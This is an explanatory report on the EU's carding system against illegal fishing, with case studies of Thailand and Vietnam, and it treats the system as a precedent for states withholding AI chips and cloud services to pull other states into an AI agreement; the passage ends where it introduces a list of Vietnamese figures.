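# EU yellow and red cards against illegal fishing, and what they show about threats to withhold AI chips and cloud services

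## How the EU warns and bans countries over illegal fishing

The European Union uses a carding system to press other countries to control illegal fishing. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, first sends a country a formal warning, or yellow card. If the country does not improve, the Commission identifies it as non-cooperating, which is a red card, and EU states must then refuse fish from its vessels. The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008* (2008), known as the IUU (illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing) Regulation, which took effect on 1 January 2010. The EU makes these decisions on its own, without a vote in any international body.

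The cards are also a precedent for a threat that an agreement on artificial intelligence might need. Developers train and run advanced AI systems on large numbers of specialised processors (AI chips). States that had agreed on rules for AI could withhold those chips, or cloud services that run on them, from states outside the agreement. This would be recruitment pressure, meaning a penalty that one state (the sender) imposes on a state outside an agreement (the target) to get it to join or apply the rules. Since 2012 one sender, the EU, has made much the same threat to more than two dozen targets, and the results have varied widely between them.

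### Why lax control in one country harms others

The Regulation defines illegal fishing as fishing in a country's waters without its permission or against its laws, or fishing that breaks international rules binding on the vessel's flag state. The flag state is the country where the vessel is registered and whose law it must obey. Fishing is unreported when the crew fails to declare the catch, or declares it falsely, to a national authority or a regional fisheries management organisation. Countries with fishing interests in an area manage shared stocks through these organisations. Fishing is unregulated when a vessel without nationality, or one from a country outside the regional organisation, fishes in a way that conflicts with the organisation's rules, so a government cannot exempt its fleet from the definition by staying out of the organisation. Fishing where no rules exist is also unregulated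 if it conflicts with a state's general responsibility to conserve marine life.

Many fish stocks move between national waters and the high seas, where a vessel is mainly under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. If that state does not track its vessels or punish offences, they can take fish that other fleets left in the water to stay within a quota, and the countries that kept to the quota lose out. The European Court of Auditors' *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (2022) cites an estimate that the worldwide illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) catch in the early 2000s was 10 to 26 million tonnes, worth $10 billion to $23 billion. The estimate is old, and its range is wide because catches that crews conceal are hard to measure.

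Some countries let foreign owners register vessels for a fee, then exercise little control over those vessels. This kind of registration, called a flag of convenience, lets owners hide their identity and switch to another flag if they face a penalty, so one permissive register can attract offenders from many countries.

Flag states share responsibility with three other kinds of state. A coastal state controls fishing in its own waters, a port state can inspect vessels that come to land their catch, and a market state decides which fish its importers may buy. Most fishing countries have several of these roles. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets out the basic rights and duties of flag and coastal states. The Compliance Agreement of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) covers how flag states control their vessels on the high seas. The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement covers stocks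 that migrate widely or straddle national waters and the high seas. The 2009 Port State Measures Agreement commits its parties to refuse port access and services to vessels engaged in IUU fishing. Each treaty relies largely on national governments to enforce it, and the EU uses its cards to put pressure on governments that fail to do so.

### What the EU can withhold

The EU's leverage comes from its role as a market state. According to the European Court of Auditors, it is the world's largest importer of fishery products, with 34% of world trade by value, and it imports 60% of the fishery products it consumes. Its imports were worth €23 billion in 2020. The 34% figure is somewhat dated, since it comes from a 2020 FAO report.

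A large market gives leverage only over countries that sell to it. Thailand, Ecuador and Vietnam had substantial exports to the EU when the Commission warned them. But the auditors found that 14 of the 27 countries that had received cards by 2022 had little or no direct fish trade with the EU. Some of the 27 had never told the Commission which of their authorities would certify catches, so they could not export fish to the EU. The Commission warns countries with so little trade because they act as flags of convenience, and fish from their vessels can reach Europe through other countries. The auditors' trade figures leave out these indirect routes, so they understate the exposure of some carded countries.

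### From catch certificate to ban

Almost every consignment of wild-caught sea fish needs a catch certificate to enter the EU. A public authority in the vessel's flag state validates the certificate to attest that the vessel caught the fish legally. Before the EU accepts a country's certificates, the country's government must notify the Commission that it has arrangements for controlling its vessels and an authority that can validate certificates. A certificate is only as reliable as the control system of the state that validated it, and the cards exist to deal with states whose systems are too weak to trust.

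Checks by EU states have been limited. In 2019 they received about 285,000 certificates, reported some kind of check on around 64% of them, and turned away 29 imports, or about one for every 10,000 certificates. Spain checked every incoming certificate, while Sweden did not check those from one "low-risk" country that supplied more than 80% of its imports. Fish that enters one EU state can circulate in all of them, so an exporter with doubtful papers could choose the state with the weakest checks. The auditors recommended that the Commission monitor the quality of checks and fix shortcomings by 2026. The Commission accepted this and responded in part by making a digital system compulsory, according to LDAC and MAC (2025), two bodies that advise the EU on fisheries.

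That system, a database named CATCH, had been available since 2019, but no EU state was using it at the time of the audit. It has been mandatory for EU importers and authorities since 10 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Illegal fishing*. The current text of the Regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires CATCH to compare the weight of fish imported under a certificate with the weight that the flag state validated. This should make it harder to use one certificate several times in different countries, which the paper system allowed. CATCH is optional for exporters and authorities outside the EU, according to a December 2025 guide from DGRM, Portugal's maritime authority. The database also cannot detect when a flag state has validated a certificate without knowing where its vessel fished.

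When reports from EU states, regional organisations or campaign groups suggest such a weakness, the Commission opens an informal dialogue. It sends the government a questionnaire, usually has an EU agency analyse a sample of the country's certificates, and visits if the government agrees. It may also offer training and guidance. Most countries reform at this stage and never receive a card. By August 2021 the EU had engaged with more than 60 countries, according to *The carding process* by the EU IUU Fishing Coalition, a group of environmental organisations. The countries that do receive cards are therefore mostly those that informal dialogue failed to persuade.

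The Commission alone decides whether to issue a yellow card. Under Article 32 of the Regulation, it must give its reasons and evidence, explain the consequences of a red card, and let the government reply. It must also allow "a reasonable time to remedy the situation", for which the Regulation sets no limit. In practice, the Commission attaches an action plan with a first deadline of six months, which it can extend. The yellow cards it lifted had lasted one to four years.

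A yellow card does not restrict trade, but it can slow it. Denmark, for example, puts imports from yellow-carded countries through in-depth verification. Under the Regulation, fish cannot go on sale during verification, and the trader pays for storage.

If the government does too little, the Commission can issue a red card. A committee of representatives from the EU states votes on the draft decision before the Commission adopts it. According to the conservation organisation WWF, the import ban starts on the date of the Commission's decision, so exporters get no grace period in the weeks before the next step. If the failure concerns a single stock or species, the EU can limit the ban to that fish.

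The ban applies only to vessels flying the country's flag, and the auditors describe two gaps that result. Owners can move their vessels to another flag and keep exporting to the EU. Foreign vessels can keep fishing in the red-carded country's waters and sell that catch to the EU with certificates from their own flag states.

The Commission then proposes that the Council, in which ministers of the EU states sit, put the country on the EU list of non-cooperating countries. The Council decides by qualified majority. It set up the list with the *Council Implementing Decision of 24 March 2014* (2014). Listing brings in the further measures of Article 38:

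- EU companies may not buy vessels that fly the country's flag, sell it EU fishing vessels, or move EU vessels to its register.
- EU vessels may not fish jointly with the country's vessels, and EU states may not authorise charter agreements with it for their vessels.
- The Commission must propose ending any fisheries agreement that allows termination on these grounds, and it may not negotiate a new one.
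- Under an amendment of 2023, EU owners must ask for their vessels' removal from the country's register within two months, and the country's vessels lose access to EU port services.

The measures on ownership and registration may hurt a country that earns money by selling its flag more than the import ban does. They also narrow the first gap, because European owners must leave the country's register, which then loses customers. A country with rich fishing grounds can instead lose a fishing partnership with the EU. Comoros, an island state in the Indian Ocean, signed an agreement in 2006 that let EU vessels fish for tuna in its waters. The Commission warned Comoros in 2015 and issued a red card in 2017, and EU vessels may no longer fish there.

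The time between these steps varies widely. The Commission warned Cameroon on 17 February 2021, and its later decision on EUR-Lex lists the main failings as an outdated legal framework, unclear procedures for registering and licensing vessels, and poor vessel monitoring. The Council listed Cameroon on 20 February 2023, two years after the warning. For Trinidad and Tobago, the last stage took under seven weeks, from the Commission's announcement of the red card on 25 September 2023 to the Council's listing on 9 November.

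To leave the list, a country must show that it has corrected the situation that led to its listing. The Council again decides by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, and it must consider whether the country has taken "concrete measures capable of achieving a lasting improvement". The Commission continues to monitor countries after their cards are lifted, and it warned Panama and Ghana a second time when it found that their efforts had slackened.

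### What the EU demands

A sender may want a target to pass a new law, such as a fisheries act with heavier fines. It may also want the target to enforce its laws, with inspectors who board vessels and courts that make owners pay, or to join a treaty. A government can do any one of these without the others, and outsiders can verify a law or a signature more easily than a change in what happens at sea.

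Article 31 of the Regulation gives more weight to what a country does about IUU fishing than to which treaties it has joined. The Commission may identify a country that fails in its duties under international law, as a flag, port, coastal or market state, to prevent, deter and eliminate IUU fishing. It must rely primarily on what the country has done about recurrent and well-documented IUU fishing by its vessels or nationals, in its waters or through its ports, and about IUU fish on its market. It must take into account whether the government answers requests to investigate, whether penalties are severe enough to take away the offenders' gains, and, for a developing country, what its authorities are able to do. Treaty membership comes last, among the elements that the Commission "shall also consider". The article names the Law of the Sea Convention, the Fish Stocks Agreement and the FAO Compliance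 Agreement, along with membership of regional organisations or agreement to apply their rules.

The EU therefore uses the cards mainly to demand laws and enforcement. Joining a treaty helps a government's case, but a country that has joined every treaty on the list can still receive a red card if its vessels fish illegally and go unpunished. Article 31 still doesn't include the Port State Measures Agreement, which was concluded a year after the EU adopted the Regulation, but the EU IUU Fishing Coalition recommends that the EU use its dialogue with other governments to promote ratification. This limits the comparison with AI, because a threat meant to bring states into an agreement would make joining the main demand.

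### When a threat should work

A simple condition describes the choice of a government under warning. It reforms when

p × L + R > C

Here p is the chance that the warning becomes a ban if the government does not reform, and L is the trade the country would lose under a ban. R is the other harm from staying under warning, such as delayed consignments, nervous buyers and a damaged reputation. C is what the government would give up to reform, including money for patrols and satellite tracking, income from lax registration, and the support of vessel owners who profit from it.

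Suppose a ban would cost a country €100 million, staying under warning costs €5 million, and reform costs €30 million (these figures are invented). If the government thinks the chance of a ban is 30%, inaction has an expected cost of €35 million, so reform is cheaper. If it thinks the chance is 20%, inaction has an expected cost of €25 million, so waiting is cheaper. The two cases differ only in how likely the government thinks a ban is. Each deadline extension may make a ban seem less likely, but it may also give a willing government the time it needs to reform.

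The EU can influence every term. Technical assistance lowers C, and closer border checks on fish from warned countries raise R. The two gaps in the ban reduce L, as does access to other markets for the same fish. If a country sells almost nothing to the EU, p × L is close to zero even if a ban is certain, so only R and the additional measures in Article 38 can influence the country.

The condition simplifies in two ways that matter for the cases. It treats a government as one actor, but exporters suffer most of L and fleet owners bear much of C, so the outcome depends on which group the government listens to. It also treats reform as a single step, but a government that can get a card lifted by passing a law has little reason to pay for enforcement as well, so the reforms it makes will depend on what the Commission checks.

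### Countries under cards today

The five countries on the Council's list are Cambodia, Cameroon, Comoros, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago, according to *European Union #228 (v.7)*, an entry in the World Trade Organization's database of import restrictions. Cambodia, Comoros, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines were already under red cards in August 2021.

Countries with only a yellow card do not appear on that list. Vietnam has been under warning since 2017, longer than any country whose yellow card the Commission had lifted by 2022. Panama and Ghana had each received a second warning by then.

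## Thailand, warned in 2015 and cleared in 2019

Thailand is one of the world's largest seafood exporters. The Commission gave it a yellow card in April 2015 and lifted the card in January 2019. In between, the Thai government replaced its main fisheries law, put satellite tracking on its commercial fleet and joined the Fish Stocks Agreement. The Commission had raised the same failings with Thailand since 2011 to little effect, so the timing is some evidence that the card helped bring about these changes.

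### Four years of talks before the card

*EU–Third Country Dialogue on IUU Fishing* (Naiki and Rakpong, 2022), a legal study of the reforms, reports that the Commission's fisheries department visited Thailand in 2011, 2012 and October 2014. Its officials found that Thailand had no national vessel monitoring system, which tracks vessels by satellite, and could not continuously monitor foreign vessels in its waters. Thai factories processed fish from many national fleets, and without tracking data neither the factories nor the authorities could prove that the fish had been caught legally. The fisheries law dated from 1947 and did not let the Department of Fisheries impose adequate penalties. The government also had no national plan against IUU fishing.

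Little changed for three years. Kadfak's *How is Unilateral Trade-Based Policy Adopted and Integrated*, which draws on interviews with officials, boat owners, campaigners and crew, records "no visible improvement" after the early visits. The government began preparing its first new law before the yellow card, but only after the October 2014 visit, when Thai officials expected one. It published the law, a Fisheries Act that provided for vessel monitoring, on 28 April 2015, one week after the card. Naiki and Rakpong consider the Act premature because it left out many of Thailand's international obligations.

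The Commission issued the card on 21 April 2015. Its notice, *EU acts on illegal fishing* (2015), gave Thailand the usual six months to carry out an action plan. In the formal decision, the Commission repeated the complaints from the three visits and added others. Some Thai vessels had fished without valid licences, and some applicants had given false information to obtain catch certificates. Thai authorities had no legal power to inspect, penalise or turn away foreign vessels in Thai ports. Thailand had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and belonged to one regional organisation, the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC), but the European Commission specifically faulted it for not joining the Fish Stocks Agreement.

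Thailand responded much faster than before. About a week after the card, the prime minister issued an order against IUU fishing, and the government set up a Command Centre for Combating Illegal Fishing, which dealt directly with the EU. On 13 November 2015, less than seven months after the card, the king signed the *Royal Ordinance on Fisheries B.E. 2558* (2015). The government amended the Ordinance in 2017 and issued about 100 ministerial decrees and announcements to fill in the details.

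Thailand also ratified the Port State Measures Agreement in 2016 and the Fish Stocks Agreement in 2017, and joined the Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement in 2017. Joining these treaties is recruitment in the strict sense, but the Ordinance came first, and the reasons the Commission later gave for lifting the card were mostly about Thai law and controls.

The Commission did not issue a red card when the six-month deadline passed, and kept the warning in place for three years and eight months. It lifted the yellow card on 8 January 2019, saying that Thailand had brought its law into line with international rules, set up deterrent penalties and strengthened its controls at sea and in port. It said Thailand now had "all the necessary policies in place". The Commission was judging laws and control systems, and did not claim that illegal fishing had fallen by any particular amount.

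### What the new rules require

The Ordinance and the decrees under it apply mainly to commercial vessels. As Naiki and Rakpong describe them, the main requirements are:

- Owners of commercial vessels of 30 gross tonnes or more must install satellite tracking and report their catches in logbooks.
- Vessels of this size must pass checks when they leave and enter port. Inspectors at the 32 busiest ports look at the vessel, its gear, its catch records and its crew.
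- Thai vessels that fish outside Thailand must carry an observer.
- An electronic system traces fish from the vessel to the port and on to the market. It links to data on 1,063 fishing ports worldwide, so that officials can cross-check what they are told.
- For the most serious offences, owners face fines of 20 million to 30 million baht (about €500,000 to €750,000), or up to five times the value of the catch if that is higher.

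Small-scale vessels, which make up about 60% of the registered fleet, are exempt from tracking. They must stay within three nautical miles of the coast, where commercial vessels may not fish. The Ordinance also limits trips outside Thai waters to 180 days. Previously, large Thai vessels could stay at sea for two to four years without a check in a Thai port.

These rules closely follow the Commission's complaints. Satellite tracking, traceability and heavier fines each address a failing identified in the 2015 decision. Thailand introduced the port checks on the Commission's advice that ports are the best place to inspect a vessel, its records and its crew together, and stored documents digitally after visiting EU officials advised it on how to prevent forgery.

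### How far Thailand enforced them

The government hired people to run the new controls. Its Fisheries Monitoring Centre had 16 staff in 2015 and 83 full-time officers by April 2017, and the government recruited another 123 officers in 2016 for inspections at sea and in port. OceanMind, a non-profit organisation, supplied software that searched the tracking data for suspicious movements, such as fishing in a closed area. Observers took longer to put in place. *Driving Improvements in Fisheries Governance Globally* (2022), a study by five conservation groups that support the cards (EJF, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, Pew and WWF), counts 80 trained observers by September 2017, the first of whom sailed in July 2016.

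Between 2015 and July 2018 the authorities recorded 4,448 cases, with fines totalling just over 400 million baht (about €10.5 million). The average fine was about 90,000 baht (€2,400). Fines for the most serious offences are 220 to 330 times as large. Twenty fines of 20 million baht would account for almost all of that total, so courts cannot have imposed many of them in more than three years.

These figures show that the maximum fines are a poor guide to what a typical offender paid, but they do not prove that the penalties were too weak. Many of the cases may have involved minor offences, such as faulty logbooks, and the total does not separate these from serious ones. A fine also deters only if it exceeds what the owner gained, and the figures do not include the value of the illegal catch.

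Penalties before and after the card cannot be compared reliably. EJF, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, Pew and WWF found no complete data on them, although they believe that penalties rose substantially. One interviewee said that before the card "there weren't a lot of rules that could be breached". The groups also report that by July 2018 the authorities had found and penalised 1,098 commercial-sized vessels without fishing licences.

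Thailand's compliance with IOTC requirements improved between 2013, before the EU's warning, and 2020, after the EU had lifted it. The IOTC checks whether members meet their obligations on matters such as catch statistics, vessel lists, observers and port inspections, and whether they do so on time. In 2013 Thailand complied with 40% of the requirements on content and 31% of those on timing. By 2020 the figures were 92% and 98%. These scores are better evidence than the government's own statements because an outside body compiled them, but many of the obligations concern reporting, and a country can send complete reports on time and still miss offences at sea.

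The commercial fleet shrank from 25,002 vessels in 2015 to 10,376 in 2020, a fall of 58%. Many older vessels failed the new standards, and some owners gave up because of the cost. Kadfak cites an estimate that about 60,000 people lost their jobs.

### Fish stocks and illegal catch

None of these figures measures how much fish Thai vessels take illegally. The number of a country's vessels on the blacklists of regional organisations is a common indicator, but it cannot show whether Thailand's illegal fishing fell, because Thailand had no vessels on those lists before the card and has had none added since. EJF, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, Pew and WWF suggest that a smaller fleet may by itself have reduced illegal fishing, which is plausible but inferred from the number of boats.

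Evidence on the stocks is encouraging but limited. Kadfak cites a 2020 study that found most catches in Thai waters in 2017 were below the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support year after year. The exception was pelagic fish, which live in open water, in the Andaman Sea off Thailand's west coast. A catch below this level can mean either that fishing pressure has eased or that few fish are left. The Maritime Executive's *Thailand’s legal reforms could bring back bad old days for fishing* reports that fish populations have begun to rebound in areas that include the Andaman Sea. The fleet has shrunk by more than half, which could explain any recovery even if the remaining vessels behave as they did before.

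Some of the Thai fishing industry also appears to have avoided the rules. Kadfak found that a local fisheries association had negotiated with provincial officials to get around central government rules on minor offences. Her fieldwork in early 2023 also indicated that some Thai catch was going to other Asian markets with looser import requirements, including China (Kadfak, Barclay and Song, *Lessons from Thailand and Australia*).

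### Whether the card caused the reform

Thailand had less trade at risk than we would expect if it reformed to protect its exports to the EU, which is the simplest explanation. In 2019–2020 the EU took about 6% of Thai fishery exports by value, against 21% for the United States and 15% for Japan. The 6% figure understates the trade at risk in 2015, because Thai exports to the EU had fallen by 2019–2020. Frozen fish exports to the EU, for example, dropped by about 75% in 2016. Kadfak ranks the EU as Thailand's fourth-largest seafood market before the reform, the same position as in 2019–2020, but gives no share, so the amount at risk in 2015 is uncertain.

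A red card would have stopped only part of this trade, because the ban covers only fish caught by Thai vessels. Shrimp, one of Thailand's main exports to the EU, comes mostly from farms, which the IUU Regulation does not cover. Most of the wild fish in Thai products came from other countries' waters, and Kadfak notes that Thai fleets did not supply the tuna canneries. Those fleets sold most of their catch in Thailand and elsewhere in Asia. The EU still focused more on controlling the Thai fleet than on the factories that processed imported fish.

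In the condition set out earlier, the trade Thailand would have lost under a ban (L) was probably modest, and the harm from staying under warning (R) seems to have mattered more. Frozen fish exports fell under a yellow card, which bans no trade. Thai officials interviewed for the conservation groups' study indicated that damage to the country's reputation mattered more than the economic effects. Officials and large seafood companies also told Kadfak and colleagues that they worried about the image of Thai seafood at least as much as about a red card.

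Reputation and trade are hard to separate in this case. If the warning had made American and Japanese buyers suspicious, it could have put more than a third of Thai fishery exports at risk, compared with the 6% that went to the EU. The EU could then have exerted more pressure than its own purchases allowed. This depends on other buyers heeding the EU's judgement, which the Regulation does not require.

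The type of government also mattered. The military had taken power in a coup in 2014, and under Thai law a cabinet can issue a royal ordinance in an emergency before parliament debates it. The government went from the prime minister's order to a complete new law in only about six months. It also wanted to improve its image at home and abroad. An EU representative told Kadfak and colleagues that an elected government would have reformed much more slowly, and Naiki and Rakpong also question whether one would have moved as fast.

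This weakens the argument from timing. The 2011 and 2012 visits took place before the coup, so the slow response then and the fast response in 2015 came from different governments. The October 2014 visit helps separate the effect of the threat from that of the change in government, because the military government was already in power and started to legislate when its officials began to expect a card. The threat probably set off the reform, and rule by decree made it fast.

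Thailand was also under pressure over forced labour. In June 2014 the US government put it in Tier 3, the lowest rank in its annual report on human trafficking. Later that year, news reports described trafficked workers on Thai fishing boats. According to Kadfak, this scandal finally led the EU to issue the card. The scandal could also have caused part of the reform, so it is difficult to credit the card with everything that followed.

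Concern about forced labour can explain Thailand's new rules on contracts, wages and crew checks, but not why it built a system to trace fish or joined the Fish Stocks Agreement, both of which match demands in the Commission's decision. Port checks and vessel tracking addressed both illegal fishing and forced labour, since officials can also use them to inspect crews and notice unusually long trips.

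Thailand's loss of EU tariff preferences, which are lower import duties for developing countries, is a weaker rival explanation. Thailand lost them in January 2015, three months before the card, but higher duties gave the government no reason to track its vessels. According to Kadfak, the loss mattered because it left the card as the only trade measure the EU could use to press Thailand. The loss also makes the export figures harder to interpret, because Thai seafood became more expensive in Europe at almost the same time as the warning. A shrimp disease and a shift to other markets also reduced exports to the EU.

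Naiki and Rakpong accept that the EU's market power mattered but argue that it cannot by itself explain the reform. Exporters can find other buyers, and Thailand could have changed its law at any time after the EU adopted the Regulation in 2008. They identify three other sources of influence. The first is expertise, because Commission officials told the Thai authorities what a working control system needed. The second is monitoring, through checks of the new systems in Thai ports. The third is agenda-setting, because the EU could bring labour conditions into talks about fishing.

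Expertise and monitoring can explain only part of Thailand's reforms. Before 2015, the Commission had already visited Thailand three times, pointed out the gaps and advised on remedies, and Thailand had done little. The advice became effective once the Commission threatened a penalty. A threat without advice might also have failed, because the government would not have known how to satisfy the Commission. Naiki and Rakpong warn against drawing general conclusions from one country.

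The evidence that the yellow card influenced Thailand's fisheries rules is fairly strong, because the government acted when it expected the card and adopted measures that the Commission had asked for. The evidence that the card was enough on its own is much weaker, because the government could rule by decree and was already trying to repair its reputation.

### Secret recommendations

The Commission publishes its reasons for a yellow card, but it keeps its recommendations to the government confidential. Naiki and Rakpong criticize this because outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission treats countries equally, how good its advice is, or whether it asks for more than international law requires. Secrecy can also suit the warned government, because publication would expose its failures.

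The legal basis of the demands is also open to dispute. The decision on Thailand relied partly on the FAO's 2001 plan of action against IUU fishing, which is voluntary, and arguably a trade threat should enforce only binding obligations. Naiki and Rakpong disagree, because the plan reflects a shared understanding among states and many binding rules have since adopted its content. They also note that Thailand did not contest the Commission's reasoning, though the procedure let it reply. But a government that wants a card lifted has little to gain from a legal argument, so Thailand's silence is weak evidence that it agreed.

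Naiki and Rakpong assess whether the EU used its power legitimately, looking separately at procedure and results, and find the record mixed. In their view, the EU does poorly on procedure, especially on labour, where it pressed for changes that the Regulation does not mention and gave the people affected no say. It does better on results, because Thailand improved its fisheries controls and its labour law.

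The dialogue between the two governments also left out most of those affected within Thailand, including boat owners, seafood companies, workers and campaign groups. An adviser to the national fisheries association told Kadfak that the head of the Command Centre had said to owners, "we invited you to listen, not to speak". She warned that rules made in this way might not last.

### The dispute over labour

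Many crew members on Thai fishing boats are migrants, often from Myanmar. Before the reform, some worked against their will, and others could not leave because they owed money to brokers or employers. The Commission's 2015 decision does not list labour conditions among Thailand's failings. But according to Naiki and Rakpong, the fisheries department included labour conditions in its comments and recommendations, and a European Parliament delegation raised them during a visit in November 2016.

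Thailand changed its labour rules alongside its fisheries rules. Vessel owners had to replace lump-sum payments with monthly wages, paid by bank transfer so that officials could check them. Migrant crew had to register, and port inspectors began to check their identity and contracts. Owners could be fined about €20,000 for each illegal worker on board. In May 2018 the EU and Thailand opened a separate, formal dialogue on labour.

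When the Commission lifted the card, Thailand had already announced that it would ratify International Labour Organization (ILO) Convention 188, which sets standards for living and working conditions on fishing vessels. It ratified the convention three weeks later, on 30 January 2019, and was the first Asian country to do so. A Thai law of the same year put much of the convention into effect, but Naiki and Rakpong found gaps in the law on accommodation, sanitation and social security. Migrants, who make up most of the workforce, could not claim full social security benefits.

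The decision to lift the card drew immediate criticism. Johnny Hansen of the International Transport Workers' Federation said that fishers were still reporting illegal fishing, debt bondage and serious labour abuse, according to Stop Illegal Fishing's *EU under fire after lifting threat to ban Thai seafood imports* (2019). He argued that the new inspections could not detect abuse and mainly gave the impression that the reforms were working. The article also cited 2018 research, which it attributed to Amnesty International, in which nearly 40% of the fishers interviewed had been trafficked into the industry. It added that in 2015 the Thai government had reported that inspections of almost 475,000 fishery workers had found no forced labour.

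The Environmental Justice Foundation (EJF), one of the groups behind the 2022 study, supported the decision. It had worked with the Thai government since 2015 and reported substantial improvements in monitoring and enforcement, according to Stop Illegal Fishing's *EJF warns Thai government it must continue fighting against illegal fishing* (2019). EJF credited the EU with "much and possibly most" of the progress, but said the industry was not yet fully ethical or sustainable and asked for a plan with dates for taking surplus vessels out of use.

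The two organisations were partly judging different things. The Commission said that the Regulation does not deal with working conditions, though better fisheries controls might help improve them. It could therefore lift the card while labour abuse continued. But the EU had made labour part of the talks, so lifting the card removed its leverage over both fishing and labour.

Kadfak's later interviews partly support both positions. Between 2020 and 2022, she interviewed 17 migrant crew members in the port of Ranong about the reform. Most reported improvements, and many mentioned greater safety, guaranteed monthly pay and less abuse by employers. But owners still kept the crew's original identity documents, which made it hard to leave a job, and some deducted the cost of the paperwork from wages. Inspectors mostly counted the crew and checked documents, and asked little about conditions on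 board. The sample is small and comes from one port, but it supports Hansen's criticism of the inspections more than his claim that little had changed.

The EU's Forced Labour Regulation, which bans products made with forced labour from the EU market, takes full effect on 14 December 2027, according to The Nation's *Thai exporters advised to prepare for EU Forced Labour Regulation*. The EU will then be able to act on labour abuse directly and will have less need to raise it through the cards.

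### Thailand's parliament loosens the rules

Boat owners paid much of the cost of the reform. They had to buy tracking equipment, pay monthly fees for it and hire staff to handle the paperwork. One owner in Ranong told Kadfak that his costs had risen by 30–40% while seafood prices had fallen by 30%. Owners could lobby politicians once parliament was debating fisheries law again.

In February 2024 Thai lawmakers voted 416 to 0 at first reading for eight draft bills to relax the 2015 rules, according to The Star's *Thai parliament begins loosening of fishery rules* (2024). The industry wanted lighter penalties, and Woraphop Viriyaroj, an opposition member who helped lead the committee on the bills, said that every party considered the existing ones excessive, according to ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers. He added that nobody wanted to return to the earlier problems with fishing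 and labour.

The unanimous vote suggests that the rules had depended on the government that imposed them. It also fits the threat condition, because after January 2019 a ban became much less likely while owners kept paying for the reform. A ban was still possible, since the EU could issue a second warning. In December 2022 Thai and EU officials were still meeting twice a year, and the EU was still asking for inspections at Thai harbours.

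The House of Representatives passed a combined bill on 25 December 2024. Its most controversial clause would allow fishing at night with fine-mesh nets, which the Ordinance banned. The mesh could be as small as 3 to 6 millimetres, according to The Nation's *Thai fisherfolk warn of ‘marine devastation’ from fine-mesh net bill* (2025), and critics said such nets would catch young fish before they could breed. Fishers' groups and environmental organisations protested while the bill was in the Senate, and 57 organisations signed an open letter against it.

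The Senate had approved the bill at first reading by 165 votes to 11, according to the Bangkok Post's *Senate votes in favour of controversial fishing bill*. After the protests, the Senate rejected the clause on fine-mesh nets by 128 votes to 8 but passed the other 70 sections. The House rejected the Senate's version by 398 votes to 3 on 19 March 2025, and the two chambers set up a joint committee, according to SeafoodSource's *Bill that would roll back Thailand’s fisheries reforms stalls in parliament*. The Senate approved the committee's compromise on 16 September 2025 and the House followed the next day, according to SeafoodSource's *Thai Parliament passes controversial amendments to Fisheries Law*.

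The compromise kept the fine-mesh nets but added conditions. The agriculture minister may approve them in designated zones, with public hearings and a review of the research every two years, according to The Thaiger's *Parliament passes Fisheries Act amendment; concerns over marine conservation*. The Department of Fisheries defended the change as a balance between conservation and fishers' livelihoods (Wipatayotin, 2025, *Fisheries Act revised amid objections*). The bill also reduces penalties, which may matter more to the EU than the nets do, because the Commission had named deterrent penalties among its reasons for lifting the card.

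After the September votes, the bill still needed royal endorsement, and the Constitutional Court could still object. It is unclear whether the changes have taken effect. In a March 2026 report to the tuna commission (IOTC, 2026), Thailand named the 2015 Ordinance "and its amendment" as its fisheries law, which could mean the new amendment or the 2017 one.

The EU's reaction is also unclear. While the bill was before the Senate, Thai critics warned that it could bring a second yellow card, according to Wipatayotin's *Fishing change risks new yellow card*, but they were not speaking for the Commission. The Commission conducts much of its dialogue in private, so it may have objected without saying so publicly.

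In August 2026 the EU ambassador met Thailand's labour minister to discuss IUU fishing and workers' rights. The ministry's account, carried by the Thai news outlet Voice TV (2026), presents Thailand as a model for other countries and mentions neither the amendment nor a new warning. The minister said that fishing vessels breaking the law had fallen from 544 in fiscal year 2018 to 7 in 2026. The ministry produced these figures itself, and they depend on how hard inspectors look. Kadfak had found that most harbour inspections had become document checks by late 2022.

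## Vietnam, under warning since 2017

Vietnam received its yellow card on 23 October 2017 and still had it in early December 2026. Thailand, also a large seafood exporter, cleared its card in under four years. The Commission has inspected Vietnam's controls five times since the warning, and each time it kept the yellow card in place without banning Vietnam's fish. Vietnam's case therefore shows what a threat can achieve when the sender maintains it for years without carrying it out.

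### Reasons for the card

The Commission held informal talks with Vietnam from 2012, according to European Sources Online, a library of EU documents. Its officials visited in May 2017 and asked the government to meet five recommendations by 30 September, according to VOV's *EU issues yellow card warning to Vietnam over fisheries exploitation*. They were to complete its fisheries rules, manage its fleet, track vessels better, certify where fish came from and stop its vessels fishing illegally abroad. The Commission decided that Vietnam had not fully met them and issued the yellow card about three weeks after the deadline.

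According to the European Commission's *Commission warns Vietnam over insufficient action to fight illegal fishing* (2017), Vietnam had no effective system of penalties to deter illegal fishing. The government had also done too little about Vietnamese vessels that fished illegally in the waters of neighbouring countries, including small Pacific island states. It had poor control over landings of fish that local factories processed and exported to the EU and elsewhere.

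As in Thailand, the card does not cover farmed fish. Most of Vietnam's seafood exports are farmed shrimp and pangasius, a freshwater catfish, so much of the industry was never at risk of a ban. Seafood exports totaled $8.3 billion in 2017, according to Fortune (2017).

Exporters of wild fish expected the warning itself to be expensive. Vietnam Law Magazine predicted that European authorities would inspect every container of Vietnamese fish, and that each inspection could take three to four weeks and cost $633. A rejected container could cost the exporter nearly $12,000.

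The first period for improvement ended on 23 April 2018, according to VietnamPlus' *EU issues yellow card warning to Vietnam over fisheries exploitation* (2017). The Commission did not issue a red card then and has kept the warning in place since.

### New laws, treaties and tracking

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a new Fisheries Law in November 2017, so soon after the yellow card that work on it must have begun earlier. Vietnam joined the Fish Stocks Agreement in December 2018 and the Port State Measures Agreement a few weeks later. It had joined both treaties within about 15 months of the card, but the EU has kept the card in place because of what happens in ports and at sea. Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung said in April 2026 that the rules were in place and the main problem was compliance, according to VietnamPlus' *Deputy PM demands tougher action to secure EC’s yellow card removal*.

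The government published these figures for 30 September 2026, which Việt Nam News and Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority* (2026) reported:

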